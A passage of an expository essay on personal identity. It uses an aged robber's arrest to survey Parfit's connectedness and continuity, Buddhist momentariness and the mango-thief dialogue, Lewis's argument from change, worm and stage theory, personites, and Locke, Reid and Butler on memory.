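# Personal identity and changing brain states: is a person just their present mental state?

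## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

The philosophy of personal identity asks what a person is and what it takes for a person to continue existing over time. One invented case raises most of its questions. A 20-year-old woman robs a shop and leaves her fingerprints on the till. Forty years later, the police match the prints and arrest a 60-year-old woman who has no memory of the robbery. The robber was reckless and thought property was a swindle, while the arrested woman is cautious, keeps a church's accounts and thinks thieves belong in prison. Did the police arrest the person who robbed the shop?

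The fingerprints are good evidence that the woman is the robber, and a court may rightly rely on them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* entry distinguishes evidence about who is who from what being the same person consists in. The woman could have lost her fingers since the robbery and still be the robber, and a stranger could in principle have identical prints. The philosophical question is what has to be true of the woman of 60, and of the forty years in between, for her to be the person who stood at the till.

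There is some reason to think nothing could make it true. Her brain has never been in quite the same condition twice, and little of what she thought and wanted at 20 is left. On the momentary view, a person is only a present mental state, or at most something very short-lived, and what we call a life is a series of such states, each much like the one before. If that is right, the person the police arrested is not the robber and no longer resembles her closely.

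### One and the same, or exactly alike

"Same" has two meanings here. Qualitative identity means being exactly alike, and numerical identity means being one and the same thing. Two white billiard balls may be exactly alike and still be two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it is no longer like it was yesterday, but it is still the same ball. The example comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), whose *Reasons and Persons* set the terms for most later work on the subject.

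The woman's friends might say that she is a different person from the one she was at 20, and they would be right about her character. But their remark is not evidence against her being the robber. Saying that she has become a different person assumes that she was there at the earlier time, and the arrest depends on whether she was.

Logicians describe numerical identity as the relation that everything has to itself and to nothing else. It is reflexive (each thing is identical to itself), symmetric (if A is B, then B is A) and transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C). It also obeys Leibniz's Law, the principle that if x is y, then everything true of x is true of y (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Identity*). On this account, identity has no degrees, so the robber and the woman in the cell are either one woman or two, however much their characters differ.

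Transitivity is the property of identity that matters most in arguments about persons. If the robber is the woman who turned 40, and the woman who turned 40 is the woman in the cell, then the robber is the woman in the cell, however little they have in common. Any relation proposed as what identity over time consists in must therefore also be transitive. Resemblance is not transitive, because the woman resembles herself a month ago, who resembled herself a month before that, but after 480 such steps the resemblance has mostly gone.

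Leibniz's Law seems at first to imply that nothing can change and remain the same thing, since the robber had dark hair and the woman in the cell has grey. The usual reply is that such facts should include times, so it is true of one woman throughout that her hair was dark at 20 and grey at 60. Defenders of the momentary view tend to think this reply dismisses the problem too quickly.

### What a present mental state includes

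Neuroscientists use "brain state" for a pattern of activity, but which pattern they mean depends on the instrument. *From Oscillations to Brain States*, a paper on brain stimulation timed to live recordings, describes states that last milliseconds in electrical recordings from the scalp, arrangements of blood flow that shift over seconds in functional magnetic resonance imaging, and conditions that last for minutes or tens of minutes in scans of metabolism. *Brain State Relays Self-Processing and Heartbeat-Evoked Cortical Responses* uses another common picture, in which the state is a point moving through a space with very many dimensions.

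Whether a brain ever returns to an earlier state therefore depends on how finely its states are defined. It returns to being awake or asleep every day, but the activity of all its cells almost certainly never repeats exactly. A new brain state also doesn't have to bring a new mental state, because a single mental state may go with several brain states, according to *Brain state identification and neuromodulation to promote recovery of consciousness*. All of these definitions describe activity and leave out most of the wiring, the connections between cells that store what the brain has learned and stay largely in place as the activity changes.

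Philosophers draw a parallel distinction between mental states. The woman in the cell has believed for thirty years that theft is wrong, but the thought has crossed her mind perhaps a few hundred times. On those occasions the belief was occurrent, meaning that it was part of what was going on in her mind. The rest of the time it was a stored state, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) entry calls dispositional. She was disposed to judge theft wrong if the subject came up, as salt is soluble even when dry. Bartlett (2018), in *Occurrent states*, argues that it is a mistake to equate "occurrent" with "conscious", as people often do, and that occurrent states are better understood as active ones.

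The claim that a person is just their present mental state comes out very differently on the two readings.

Suppose "present mental state" means the occurrent state. Then the person in the cell at this moment is a worry about the lawyer, a sore back and the sound of a door. Her convictions are part of her only while she is thinking of them, and the same is true of her knowledge of English. When she sleeps without dreaming, she doesn't exist, because she has no occurrent mental state. Parfit discusses a related but less extreme idea, which he takes from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. A "day-person" exists only as long as a stream of consciousness is unbroken, so it lasts about sixteen hours and dies on falling asleep. Parfit grants that the concept fits something real, since an unbroken stream does run from waking to sleeping. He objects that it draws the boundary in an unimportant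 place, because a night's sleep interrupts consciousness without disturbing a person's memories, beliefs and plans.

If the present state instead includes everything stored, the claim is much less radical. At any instant, the woman's stored state includes nearly everything her friends would mention if asked what she is like, and it hardly differs from her stored state an hour ago. Most of her beliefs this morning are ones she had while she slept, and she has them now because she had them then.

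The stored reading also has trouble describing only the present, because whether something is a memory depends partly on the past. According to Parfit, someone remembers an experience in the ordinary sense when they seem to remember it, they did have it, and the apparent memory depends on the experience in the normal causal way. He imagines a climber who is knocked unconscious by a fall. A companion later tells him what he shouted just before the fall, and years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, but he does not remember it, because his apparent memory comes from his friend's account. Now suppose that the woman of 60 did seem to recall the robbery. Whether she was remembering it would depend on what happened in a shop forty years earlier, and inspecting her mind today could not settle that by itself. A defender of the momentary view can appeal to apparent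 memories, which do not require a past experience, but then a "present mental state" contains a good deal less than it seemed to.

### Connectedness and continuity

If something mental makes the woman the robber, it has to be a relation between their states. In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), Parfit distinguished two such relations that earlier writers had tended to blur. Some mental links are direct, such as those between an experience and the memory of it, an intention and the act that carries it out, or two expressions of one lasting trait. His 1984 book adds beliefs and desires that a person continues to hold. Psychological connectedness consists of these direct links, and it can be strong, weak or nearly absent. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. Parfit thought "strong" could not be defined precisely, but he proposed a threshold: connectedness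 is strong enough if one day is joined to the next by at least half as many direct links as almost every real person has from day to day.

Some arithmetic shows how much the two can differ. Assume that a person loses 1% of her mental links each month, old and new links at the same rate, and forms new ones to replace them. After n months, the share of the robber's original links that survives is 0.99 to the power n.

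| Time since the robbery | Share of the robber's links that remain |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 99% |
| 1 year | 89% |
| 5 years | 55% |
| 10 years | 30% |
| 20 years | 9% |
| 40 years (480 months) | 0.8% |

If the robber had 10,000 links, the woman in the cell has about 80 of them, so almost no connectedness remains between the two. But in each of the 480 months she kept 99% of the links she had the month before, so there is still continuity between them.

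The table also shows why identity cannot consist in connectedness. If the half-mark is applied to stretches of five years instead of single days, the woman at 25 is strongly connected to the robber at 20 (55%), and the woman at 30 to the woman at 25 (55%), but the woman at 30 is not strongly connected to the robber (30%). Strong connectedness, unlike identity, is therefore not transitive. Continuity is transitive, which is why people who think identity consists in something mental appeal to it, even though Parfit thought connectedness was more important.

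The 1% rate is an assumption chosen to keep the sums simple, and the result is sensitive to it. At a tenth of that rate, she would keep 62% of her links after forty years. If one link in ten never faded (her first language, say, or a quick temper) and the rest faded at 1% a month, she would keep about 11%. It is also unclear what counts as a link. Someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes, in a sense, that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on, and nobody would want to count each of these separately. Parfit's relation depends on the strength of links as well as their number, so one lasting conviction may matter more than a thousand trivial memories. Under any of these adjustments, slow enough change leaves continuity intact, however much connectedness is lost.

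Parfit argued in 1973 that identity can be all-or-nothing even though the links that underlie it come in degrees. He compared it to kinship. All of a man's relatives are equally his relatives, but a third cousin is not as closely related to him as his mother. Being a relative has no degrees "in its logic", but it does in its nature. On this account the woman in the cell is the robber, without qualification, even though the links that make her so have weakened. This is part of what he later called reductionism, the view that a person's lasting over time consists only in physical and mental events and the relations between them. He also suggested that people might speak of an "earlier self" where the links have weakened a great deal, much as historians divide England into Anglo-Saxon, medieval and Tudor. He warned against taking such talk literally, and it suits only sudden changes, whereas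 the woman's life in the table contains no month in which one self replaced another.

### Three claims that often travel together

In 1736 the English bishop Joseph Butler attacked John Locke's theory, which tied a person's identity to consciousness of past acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) quotes the passage. If Locke were right, Butler wrote, today's self would not be yesterday's but another like it, and it would be a fallacy to charge ourselves with anything we did or to suppose we have a stake in what happens to us tomorrow. He meant this as a reduction to absurdity, and it combines three claims: that a person exists only now, that only the present self matters, and that whoever can be blamed for an act is gone soon after it.

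Someone could believe that people last for eighty years and still hold that only the present self matters. The American philosopher John Perry comes close to this view. According to Parfit, Perry is a reductionist who accepts that people persist, but he thinks the fact that a future pain will be mine gives me no more reason to prevent it than I have to prevent a stranger's, unless it would interfere with my present projects. Conversely, a woman who believed that a successor would replace her tomorrow might still care a great deal about the successor, as parents care about their children, and might have good reason to.

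The claim about blame is also separate. A human being may last a lifetime while the agent, the thing that weighs reasons and can answer for a choice, lasts a few seconds. Philosophers call this a time-slice agent, and one can believe in time-slice agents without any view about how long human beings last. Even if people were momentary, it would still be an open question whether a later person could inherit an earlier one's guilt, as an heir may inherit a debt.

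The robbery helps to separate these positions, because the forty years matter only to some of them. If a person exists only for a moment, or if agents last for seconds, then a robber the police catch five minutes later is already a different person or agent, and the forty years add nothing. If connectedness is what counts, the robber caught after five minutes is fully guilty, and the woman of 60 may be much less so. Arguments from how much she has changed therefore do not support the momentary view, though people often use them that way.

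### The main answers

On the momentary view, the woman in the cell is not, strictly, the robber. Some defenders of this view, the stage theorists, still accept that "she robbed a shop" is true of her, because of how she is linked to an earlier person-stage (a person as they are at one moment). On psychological views, she is the robber because an unbroken chain of mental links, with the right sort of cause, joins the two. On brain-based views, she is the robber because she has the same living brain, and on animal views, because she is the same living organism. On the remaining view, her identity is a further fact beyond all of these, such as the presence of the same soul.

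According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey, most philosophers who have written on the question since the early twentieth century have favoured some psychological view, though there is no consensus about what sort of thing a person is. The psychological and physical views give different answers mainly in imaginary cases, in which surgeons move brains or machines copy them. In real lives the mental chain runs through one brain in one body, so defenders of both views agree that the police have arrested the right woman. They disagree about why she is the same person as the robber, and about how much follows from that when she has kept so little of the robber's mind.

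## Arguments that a person exists only for a moment

Buddhist philosophers in India argued that nothing can outlast the moment in which it arises. Modern metaphysicians have argued that when a thing seems to change, the old and new conditions must belong to different things. Both arguments apply to pots and trees as much as to people, and neither depends on how much a person's opinions have changed.

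### Why nothing could last

Vasubandhu, an Indian Buddhist of the fourth or fifth century CE, wrote a handbook of Buddhist doctrine, the *Treasury of the Abhidharma*, and ended his commentary on it with a chapter against the existence of the self. He thought that what people call a person is a shifting collection of physical events, feelings, ideas, dispositions and moments of consciousness. His most general reason for denying that any of these lasts has to do with destruction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vasubandhu* entry reconstructs the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

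1. Nothing can change. A thing is what it is because of certain characteristics, so anything with different characteristics is a different thing.
2. Nothing causes destruction. A cause and its result are both real, but when a pot breaks, the supposed result is that there is no pot, and the absence of a pot is not a real thing.
3. Things do perish, so they must perish by their own nature.
4. A thing whose nature is to perish has that nature from the start, and so perishes as soon as it has arisen. A thing without that nature could never acquire it, because nothing changes.
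5. Everything that arises from causes is impermanent, and therefore perishes at once.

The claim that destruction needs no cause is probably the weakest, since hammers seem to destroy pots. A Buddhist can answer that the hammer helps to produce the shards, which are real, and that the pot's absence is not a further item in need of a cause. In *The Tattvasangraha*, an eighth-century work, Shantarakshita and Kamalashila allow that "destruction" has a cause when the word refers to a momentary thing, and deny it only when the word refers to a thing's absence. But if the absence of a pot is nothing at all, it is hard to see why the pot's own nature has to account for it. In ordinary life people also cause absences, as when someone pulls out the plug and causes there to be no water in the bath.

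The claim that whatever perishes by nature must perish at once is also doubtful. A carbon-14 atom decays without a trigger, and as far as physicists can tell, an old atom is no closer to decay than a new one. It seems to perish by its own nature and to stay the same until it does, yet half of any sample remains after about 5,700 years. Vasubandhu could reply that the atom is really a long series of atoms, each replacing the one before, but that assumes the conclusion he was trying to prove.

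Vasubandhu's view also requires time to have smallest parts. He holds that when one thing perishes, another of the same kind takes its place in the next moment. If time is continuous, there is no next moment, because there is always another instant between any two.

If the argument works, what looks like one lasting thing is a series of very brief things, each of which causes the next. Modern interpreters often compare this to the still frames of a film. A person is such a series, and "I" is a convenient name for it. On Vasubandhu's account, even a decision doesn't need a self to make it. A recollection gives rise to an interest, which leads to deliberation, then to effort and finally to action, and he asks what is left for a self to do.

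### The mango thief

Buddhists also believed that people reap the results of their deeds, often in a later life, so they had to explain how anyone could deserve anything if nobody lasts. The best-known answer comes from a dialogue between a king, Milinda, and a monk, Nagasena, which scholars date to between 100 BCE and 200 CE. In *Questions on Distinguishing Characteristics*, John Kelly's translation on Access to Insight, the king asks whether people would escape their evil deeds if nothing passes from one body to the next. Nagasena asks why a man who steals another man's mangoes should be punished, since the fruit he took is not the fruit the owner planted. The king answers that the stolen mangoes came from the planted ones.

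In another passage of the dialogue, reproduced on Sacred Texts, the thief himself makes this defence before the king. In the Chinese version, the *Nāgasena Bhikṣu Sūtra*, the king finds the thief guilty because the owner planted the tree and let it take root and bear fruit.

A woman imprisoned for robbing a shop could argue that the robber no longer exists and that she is someone else, much as the thief argues that the mangoes he took are not the ones the owner planted. Nagasena would reply that she came from the robber as the fruit came from the planted mango, and that this is enough for her to deserve punishment.

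The mango story shows that a claim to property can survive a change in the object owned, since the fruit still belongs to the owner even though he never planted that particular fruit. But the king wanted to know about inherited guilt, and the story is about inherited ownership. Nobody in it doubts that the man on trial is the man who took the mangoes, so nobody is held responsible for what a predecessor did.

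Causal descent is also very common. If the robber had brought up a son on the proceeds, the son would owe much of what he is to the robbery, but no court would jail him for it. Mark Siderits, a philosopher who has written on Buddhist views of the person, says that responsibility requires the "right sorts" of causal connection. Hanner (2016), in *Moral Agency under the No-Self Premise*, points out that Siderits does not explain which sorts those are.

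In *The Soul theory of the Buddhists*, Stcherbatsky's (1919) translation of Vasubandhu, an opponent asks how an action that no longer exists can have a result. Vasubandhu answers that a seed produces fruit indirectly, by giving rise to a sprout, then a stem, leaves and a flower. The flower produces the right kind of fruit only because the seed's capacity has come down to it through this series. An action likewise starts a series of changes in someone's stream of mental and physical events, and the last of them produces the result.

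He also explained, with a comparison, why a deed does not go on having effects forever. If a gardener dyes the flowers of a citron tree red, the fruit will be pink inside, but the seeds of that fruit will grow into trees that bear ordinary yellow citrons.

This answer requires only that each moment acts on the next, so Vasubandhu need not assume that the past is real. Buddhist schools disagreed about whether past and future things are real. buddhadharma.co's *Sarvāstivāda Abhidharma* says the Sarvāstivāda school held that they are. If the past is real, an old deed still exists and can have effects.

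This view leaves open whether the later person is the one who did the deed. In *The Questions of King Milinda*, the king at first insists that he is a different person from the baby he once was. Nagasena replies that in that case the king has had no mother, father or teacher. Nagasena himself holds that the adult is "neither the same nor another".

The claim that the adult is neither the same person as the baby nor a different one sounds like a contradiction. According to Hanner, Siderits reads it as a remark about two levels of truth. Strictly speaking, there are only brief events, so no persons exist to be the same or different. In the ordinary sense, which lets us group events into persons for convenience, the adult and the baby are the same person. Blame also belongs to the ordinary level, and causal facts about the events support it. A reader who wanted to know whether the woman *really*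 deserves prison may feel that this doesn't answer the question. Hanner also argues that Vasubandhu could not do without the ordinary idea of a lasting self, because people who have not reached liberation give gifts and keep the moral rules in the expectation that they will be happy after death.

### Recognising by touch what one has seen

The Nyaya philosophers, Hindu logicians who believed in a lasting self, thought that everyday recognition refutes the Buddhist view. If a man sees a mango on a table, then later picks it up in the dark and recognises it, neither sight nor touch alone can tell him that it is the same mango. If one subject saw it and another touched it, the second would be no more justified than a stranger in thinking "this is what I saw". They concluded that a single subject must have done both. Wisdom Library's *The Buddhist Philosophy of Universal Flux* gives a version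 with taste. The sight of a fruit often makes us want to taste it, so whatever sees the colour must once have enjoyed the taste, like a spectator looking out through two windows.

Vasubandhu answers a similar challenge from the Personalists, Buddhists who believed in a person over and above the stream of events. If one moment of consciousness can remember what another perceived, they ask, why doesn't one man remember what another man saw? In Stcherbatsky's translation, Vasubandhu replies that the two men's moments are not related as cause and effect. Within one stream, the earlier perception gradually gives rise to the memory, provided other conditions also hold, such as attention to the object, a related idea, and freedom from pain, grief and distraction. Recognition then follows from memory.

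The Personalist also asks who owns a memory if there is no self. Vasubandhu replies that ownership here is only causation, so a memory belongs to whatever produced it.

This explanation works quite well for the mango. The moment of touching it in the dark contains both the feel of the fruit and an image passed down from the earlier moment of seeing it. Since both are present together, the comparison doesn't need a subject that existed before it. The man recognises the mango and the stranger does not, because the earlier seeing helped cause the man's present state but not the stranger's.

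It is less clear which causes should count. Matthew Kapstein, another scholar of Buddhist thought whom Hanner discusses, reads Vasubandhu as saying, roughly, that a memory is a mental event that an earlier thought helped cause and whose content suitably resembles that thought's object. Kapstein points out that Pythagoras's thought of his theorem helped cause countless schoolchildren to think of it, but they are not remembering his thought. Parfit's climber, who seems to recall a shout only because a friend told him about it, raises the same difficulty. To exclude such cases, Vasubandhu has to require that the thought and the memory occur in the same stream, and Kapstein believes this brings back the identity that the theory was meant to do without.

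Vasubandhu compares a life to a fire crossing a prairie. No flame lasts long, but one can tell that fire from another by following how the flames spread from tuft to tuft. If a stream of consciousness can be followed in a similar way, then calling it the "same stream" over time does not assume anything permanent. It is less certain that every stream can be followed this way, and imaginary cases in which one stream divides into two raise doubts that it can.

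The only thing the Nyaya objection assumes about time is that the seeing and the touching happen at different times, which is uncontroversial. The Buddhist answer requires that a cause can produce its effect after the cause has ceased to exist.

### One thing cannot be both bent and straight

At four o'clock the robber is bent over the till, and a minute later she is standing straight. Nothing can be both bent and straight. But if the woman at four o'clock is numerically identical to the woman a minute later, then by Leibniz's Law she seems to be both.

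A woman can be bent at four o'clock and straight a minute later. One way to avoid a contradiction is to include the times, so that she is bent-at-four and straight-at-one-minute-past. The American philosopher David Lewis, who gave the argument from changing shape its best-known form in the 1980s, thought that this reply misdescribes shapes. It turns being bent into a relation between a woman and a time, as being an aunt is a relation between a woman and a child. But a shape seems to be something a thing has in itself, regardless of what else there is. Lewis concluded that the bent thing and the straight thing are two different parts of one woman. A road can be narrow in one town and wide in the next because those are different stretches of it, and on his view people are spread out in time in much the same way.

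This argument depends on how strongly one feels that shapes can't be relations to times, and many philosophers don't feel this strongly. They think that for a lasting thing, having a shape just is having it at a time, and that Lewis describes this fact correctly but wrongly treats it as a problem.

The argument also assumes that the past is as real as the present, a view called eternalism. Presentists, who believe that only present things exist, can say that the robber *is* straight and *was* bent. There is then no conflict, because her being bent is no longer a fact. One difficulty for presentism is that special relativity provides no single present for the whole universe. But presentism matters here because people sometimes arrive at the momentary view by reasoning that only the present is real. That premise contradicts an assumption of the best modern argument for the view. It also doesn't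 imply the view, because even if only the present exists, the woman in the cell may be something that existed forty years ago.

If the argument succeeds, there are different bearers wherever there is change. Blood, breath and brain activity change all the time, so the bearers must be extremely short-lived. Most defenders hold that they are instantaneous. Kaiserman's *Stage Theory and the Personite Problem* uses the name four-dimensionalism for the view that an object has, for each instant of its life, a part that exists only at that instant. When the object is a person, these parts are person-stages.

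### Worms and stages

Four-dimensionalists agree that there are person-stages and that there are longer things composed of them. They disagree about which of these are people.

According to worm theorists, a person is the whole series of stages, a "worm" stretched out through time. The stages must all stand in the right relation to one another, which Kaiserman calls R. R might be psychological continuity or the continuity of a living body, depending on one's theory of personal identity. The series must also be maximal, meaning that it leaves out no stage that stands in R to all the rest. On worm theory, then, the woman in the cell is the robber, because a single worm has one part bent over a till and another part sitting on a bunk. Worm theorists accept everything that the argument from change is supposed to prove, but they deny that a person exists only for a moment.

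Stage theorists hold that a person is a single momentary stage. The best-known defenders are Theodore Sider, in *Four Dimensionalism* (2001), and Katherine Hawley, in *How Things Persist*. Stage theory is the closest modern view to Vasubandhu's, with a different explanation of why ordinary statements about the past are true.

Suppose the woman in the cell says "I robbed a shop." On stage theory, "I" refers to a stage that exists only now. Kaiserman explains that past and future claims about a stage depend on its temporal counterparts, the other stages that stand in R to it. So her statement is true because an earlier stage, linked to the present one by R, robs a shop. Lewis had treated claims about possibility in the same way. On his account, "I could have been a doctor" is true because someone very like me in another possible world is a doctor.

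On this view, the present stage *existed* forty years ago, although it does not exist at any time forty years ago, which sounds like nonsense. Kaiserman accepts both claims. The first is a tensed statement, and it is true because the stage has a counterpart at the earlier time. The second is about where in time the stage itself is located. Critics may find this incredible, and he replies that he is suspicious of anyone who claims to have intuitions about what is timelessly the case. Still, a stage theorist who tells the police that they have the right woman means only that the prisoner has the right sort of predecessor, which is weaker than what most people would mean.

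Stage theory also gives the wrong number of people in some cases. There are very many stages in the cell over an hour, but nobody would count that many prisoners. Sider concedes that when we count people over a period, we may be counting worms. However, stage theory gives the expected number of people at any one time, even in imaginary cases where one person divides, while worm theorists have to say something odd about how many people there were before the division.

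Worm theory and stage theory both require eternalism, the view that past and future things are as real as present ones. If earlier stages were not real, a worm would have no past parts and a stage would have no earlier counterparts, so nothing would make "I robbed a shop" true.

### Whether an instant is long enough for a thought

People think, and thinking seems to take time. If an instantaneous stage cannot think, it cannot be a person.

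There is some support for the idea that thoughts take time. *The Problem of Too Many Mental Tokens Reconsidered* draws on Duncan (2015), who argued from neuroscience and from what thinking is like that every thought has a minimum duration. The paper also discusses an observation by the British philosopher Peter Geach. A pain can swell and fade, but we grasp the thought that grass is green all at once, not "grass" first and "green" afterwards. This doesn't mean we grasp it in an instant, since a thought could take half a second without its first half being a thought.

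Stage theorists usually answer that a stage can be thinking because of the stages before and after it. A car can be travelling at 50 kilometres an hour at noon, although it covers no distance at that instant, because its speed depends on where it is just before and just after. Stage theorists must explain robbing a shop in the same way, since an instantaneous stage does not last long enough to demand the money, take it and run.

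The reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument from change harder to defend. That argument assumed that a thing has its shape in itself, regardless of anything at other times. If a stage can be thinking only because of neighbouring stages, then one of the most important facts about a person is a relation to other times, and an opponent may ask why shapes should not be relations to times as well. Stage theorists could avoid this by making stages long enough for a thought. But things can change during half a second, so the argument from change would then apply to the stages themselves.

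The difficulty mainly concerns occurrent states, such as conscious thoughts. The woman's stored belief that theft is wrong can more easily exist at an instant, because a disposition can exist without being exercised. A person-stage is an instantaneous part of a whole human being, including the brain and its wiring, so it has her convictions even if it is too brief for her to think about them.

### Personites

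Mark Johnston, an Australian philosopher, argued in two articles of 2016 and 2017 that four-dimensionalism would undermine ordinary morality. He starts from the fact that a worm contains a great many shorter worms. One began at the robber's birth and ended five minutes after the robbery, and another began this morning and will end tonight. Johnston calls these shorter worms personites. They have the same kind of stages as a person, with the same thoughts and pains, but worm theorists do not count them as people because each is only part of a longer worm.

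An 80-year life lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, so even if personites could begin and end only on whole seconds, it would contain roughly three billion billion of them. Two-thirds of the personites in the cell on the day of the arrest began after the robbery, because 40 of the 60 years in which they could have begun came after it.

If personites matter morally, most of what we do is wrong. Kaiserman describes several of Johnston's examples. Anyone who makes a sacrifice now for a later benefit imposes it on personites that will be gone before the benefit arrives. Anyone who keeps a promise forces personites that never promised anything to carry it out. Imprisoning the woman would punish a huge number of personites that were never in the shop.

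Johnston's argument that they do matter, as Kaiserman presents it, runs as follows:

1. Every possible person has moral status.
2. If two things are exactly alike in themselves, whatever their surroundings or history, then either both have moral status or neither does.
3. Every personite is exactly like some possible person.
4. So every personite has moral status.

A worm theorist can hardly deny that every personite is exactly like some possible person, though this claim sounds the strangest. Take the personite that begins on the woman's 30th birthday and ends on her 31st. It seems possible for a person to come into existence fully formed, as Athena did in myth, and a person can certainly die at 31. So there could have been a person who lived for just that year and was exactly like the personite throughout. The only difference is that the personite is preceded and followed by other stages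 of the woman's life.

The claim that exact likeness brings equal moral status has respectable precedents. Johnston points out that people have rightly extended moral concern to new groups when they discovered how similar they were to individuals who already received it.

A worm theorist might argue that the sacrifices are voluntary. When a woman decides to learn Hungarian for a trip next year, every personite present shares her thought and so decides along with her. But a personite that will end before the trip also shares her belief that it will enjoy the trip. That belief is false, so the personite's consent does little to justify its sacrifice.

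Kaiserman thinks that the argument defeats worm theory but not stage theory. On stage theory, people are stages, and a year-long worm is not a person in any possible world, however self-contained it is. The argument requires some personites to be exactly like possible people, and on stage theory none are. Kaiserman sees no reason for a stage theorist to accept the reply that such worms would matter morally whatever we call them. To a stage theorist, worms are like the object composed of Kaiserman and Mick Jagger, which has parts that matter but which nobody thinks deserves concern in its own right.

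Kaiserman discusses a better reply for Johnston's side. The present stage has a long past and a future because of its counterparts. It would then seem arbitrary to deny that other instantaneous things with shorter pasts or futures exist in exactly the same place, and these would be perfect duplicates of the person. Kaiserman answers that only one thing is there, and that it stands in many different counterpart relations to other stages. It has existed for forty years relative to one relation and for a few seconds relative to another. What the woman ought to do depends on the one relation that matters, and identifying that relation is the task of a theory of personal identity.

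Noonan (2022), in *The Personite Problem and the Stage-Theoretic Reply*, argues that this does not leave stage theorists better off than worm theorists. He reworks the problem so that it applies to stage theorists, and grants that they can escape it by rejecting one of its assumptions. But if stage theorists may reject that assumption, so may worm theorists, and doing so is enough to block Johnston's argument against them too.

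The problem of short thoughts suggests a similar conclusion. If a stage can think and feel only because of its neighbouring stages, then an exact duplicate that existed for one instant, with nothing before or after it, would think and feel nothing, and it is hard to see why it would have moral status. A stage theorist who accepts this can no longer claim that exactly similar things have equal moral status. A worm theorist can then reject that claim too, and say that personites lack moral status because they are only stretches of a longer life.

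The personite problem is therefore weak support for stage theory over worm theory, and no support for the four-dimensionalism they share. Kaiserman notes that the problem arises for anyone who thinks that many shorter-lived things occupy the same place as a person, whether or not those things are parts of the person. It does not arise for someone who thinks that the woman in the cell is one thing, wholly present at every moment of her life, and that no shorter-lived things share her place. That person has to find another answer to the argument from change, by treating shapes as relations to times or by denying that the past is real.

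## Thought experiments about memory, division and gradual change

Another line of argument starts from what is special about people, chiefly memory of their pasts and self-awareness. Philosophers in this tradition imagine cases in which someone's memories are separated from their body, and ask whether the person would go with the memories or the body. The tradition began in the 1690s with the English philosopher John Locke.

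### The prince and the cobbler

In *Of Identity and Diversity*, Locke distinguished a person from a "man", meaning a human animal. A man remains the same man by being the same living body, which carries on one life while its matter is replaced, as an oak does when it grows from a sapling into an old tree. A person is a thinking being that can consider itself as itself at different times and places. It does this through consciousness of what it thinks and does, so Locke concluded that a person extends exactly as far back as this consciousness can reach.

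Locke then imagined that a prince's soul, carrying the consciousness of the prince's past life, enters the body of a cobbler whose own soul has just left. He thought everyone would see that this is the same person as the prince, accountable only for what the prince did. The neighbours would take him for the cobbler, and they would be right that he is the same man. The soul matters here mainly because it carries the memories. Locke said that if he were as conscious of having seen Noah's flood as he was of having seen the Thames overflow the previous winter, he could not doubt that he was the one who saw it, whatever he was made of.

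Locke used the idea mainly to explain accountability. He called "person" a "forensic term", meaning a term for assigning actions, and the credit or blame for them, to whoever should answer for them. According to Madden, in *Personal Identity and the Self*, Locke used "self" for a self-aware being as it appears to itself, and "person" for the same being as viewed from outside, in law and morality. Locke thought that punishing someone for a deed they could never be made conscious of was no different from creating them miserable.

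On this view, if the woman who has forgotten robbing a shop at 20 could never recover the memory, she is the same woman as the robber but a different person, and she does not deserve prison. Locke accepted consequences of this kind. He pointed out that the law does not punish the sober man for what the madman did. Drunkenness was harder for him to explain, because courts did punish people for what they had done when drunk, even if they remembered nothing. Locke replied that a court cannot tell real forgetting from pretence, so it punishes the drunkard for the deed that has been proved. He added that on Judgment Day, when nobody can hide anything, it may be that no one will have to answer for what they know nothing of.

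So Locke has to say that the court, through no fault of its own, sometimes punishes a person who did nothing. Many people would blame the drunkard even if they were certain he had forgotten, and would not think this a mistake.

### The brave officer

Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, argued that Locke's rule contradicts itself. Futility Closet's *Mistaken Identity* (2008) reprints his example. A schoolboy is flogged for robbing an orchard, later captures an enemy flag as an officer, and becomes a general late in life. When he captures the flag, he is conscious of the flogging. As a general, he is conscious of capturing the flag but has entirely forgotten the flogging.

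Suppose the rule is that a later person is the same as an earlier one exactly when the later one can remember the earlier one's experiences. Then:

1. The officer remembers the boy's flogging, so the officer is the boy.
2. The general remembers taking the standard, so the general is the officer.
3. Identity is transitive, so the general is the boy.
4. The general does not remember the flogging, so the general is not the boy.

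According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is uncertain whether Locke held a rule this strict. Anyone who does hold it has to change it, usually by allowing chains of memory. The general is then the same person as the boy because he remembers the experiences of someone who remembered the boy's experiences. A chain of any length is enough for identity, so the contradiction disappears.

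But the repair also reverses Locke's verdict on the woman in the cell. At 25 she presumably remembered the robbery well, at 30 she remembered being 25, and so on up to the arrest. This chain makes her the robber, and so responsible for something she knows nothing about, which Locke wanted to rule out. His moral point concerned the direct link between a person and a deed, but only the indirect link is transitive, as identity is. Parfit later drew the same distinction between connectedness, which consists of direct links, and continuity, which consists of chains of them.

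Chains of memory also break every night, since nobody can remember dreamless sleep. Later versions of the theory therefore include beliefs and traits, which persist through sleep.

In *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed*, Butler objected that consciousness of personal identity "presupposes, and therefore cannot constitute, personal identity". Ayers notes that Leibniz had made much the same point earlier. People can remember only their own experiences. To know that an apparent memory is real, we must therefore already know that the person who has it is the same person who had the experience, so defining identity in terms of memory is circular.

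The standard reply, which Sydney Shoemaker and Terence Penelhum developed around 1970, replaces memory with quasi-memory. Someone quasi-remembers an experience if they seem to remember it, *somebody* had it, and the apparent memory depends on that experience in the right causal way. Ordinary memory is the special case in which the person remembering is the one who had the experience. This definition avoids circularity as long as the "right causal way" doesn't presuppose personal identity. Requiring a cause that stays within one person would presuppose it, but requiring a trace that one brain has preserved would not, because we can follow a brain through time without asking whose it is.

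Butler objected that Locke's theory leads to the momentary view, because consciousness is never the same from one moment to the next. He also showed how to block this inference by pointing out that different perceptions can have the same object. Two glances at a tree may be glances at the same tree, and a person's successive states of self-awareness may likewise be awareness of a single self. This is a good reply to anyone who argues directly from changing mental states to changing people, though it doesn't show that there is a single self. Butler thought each person's certainty of this was enough, but a replacement who came into existence this morning with a full set of quasi-memories would feel just as certain.

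### One procedure described twice

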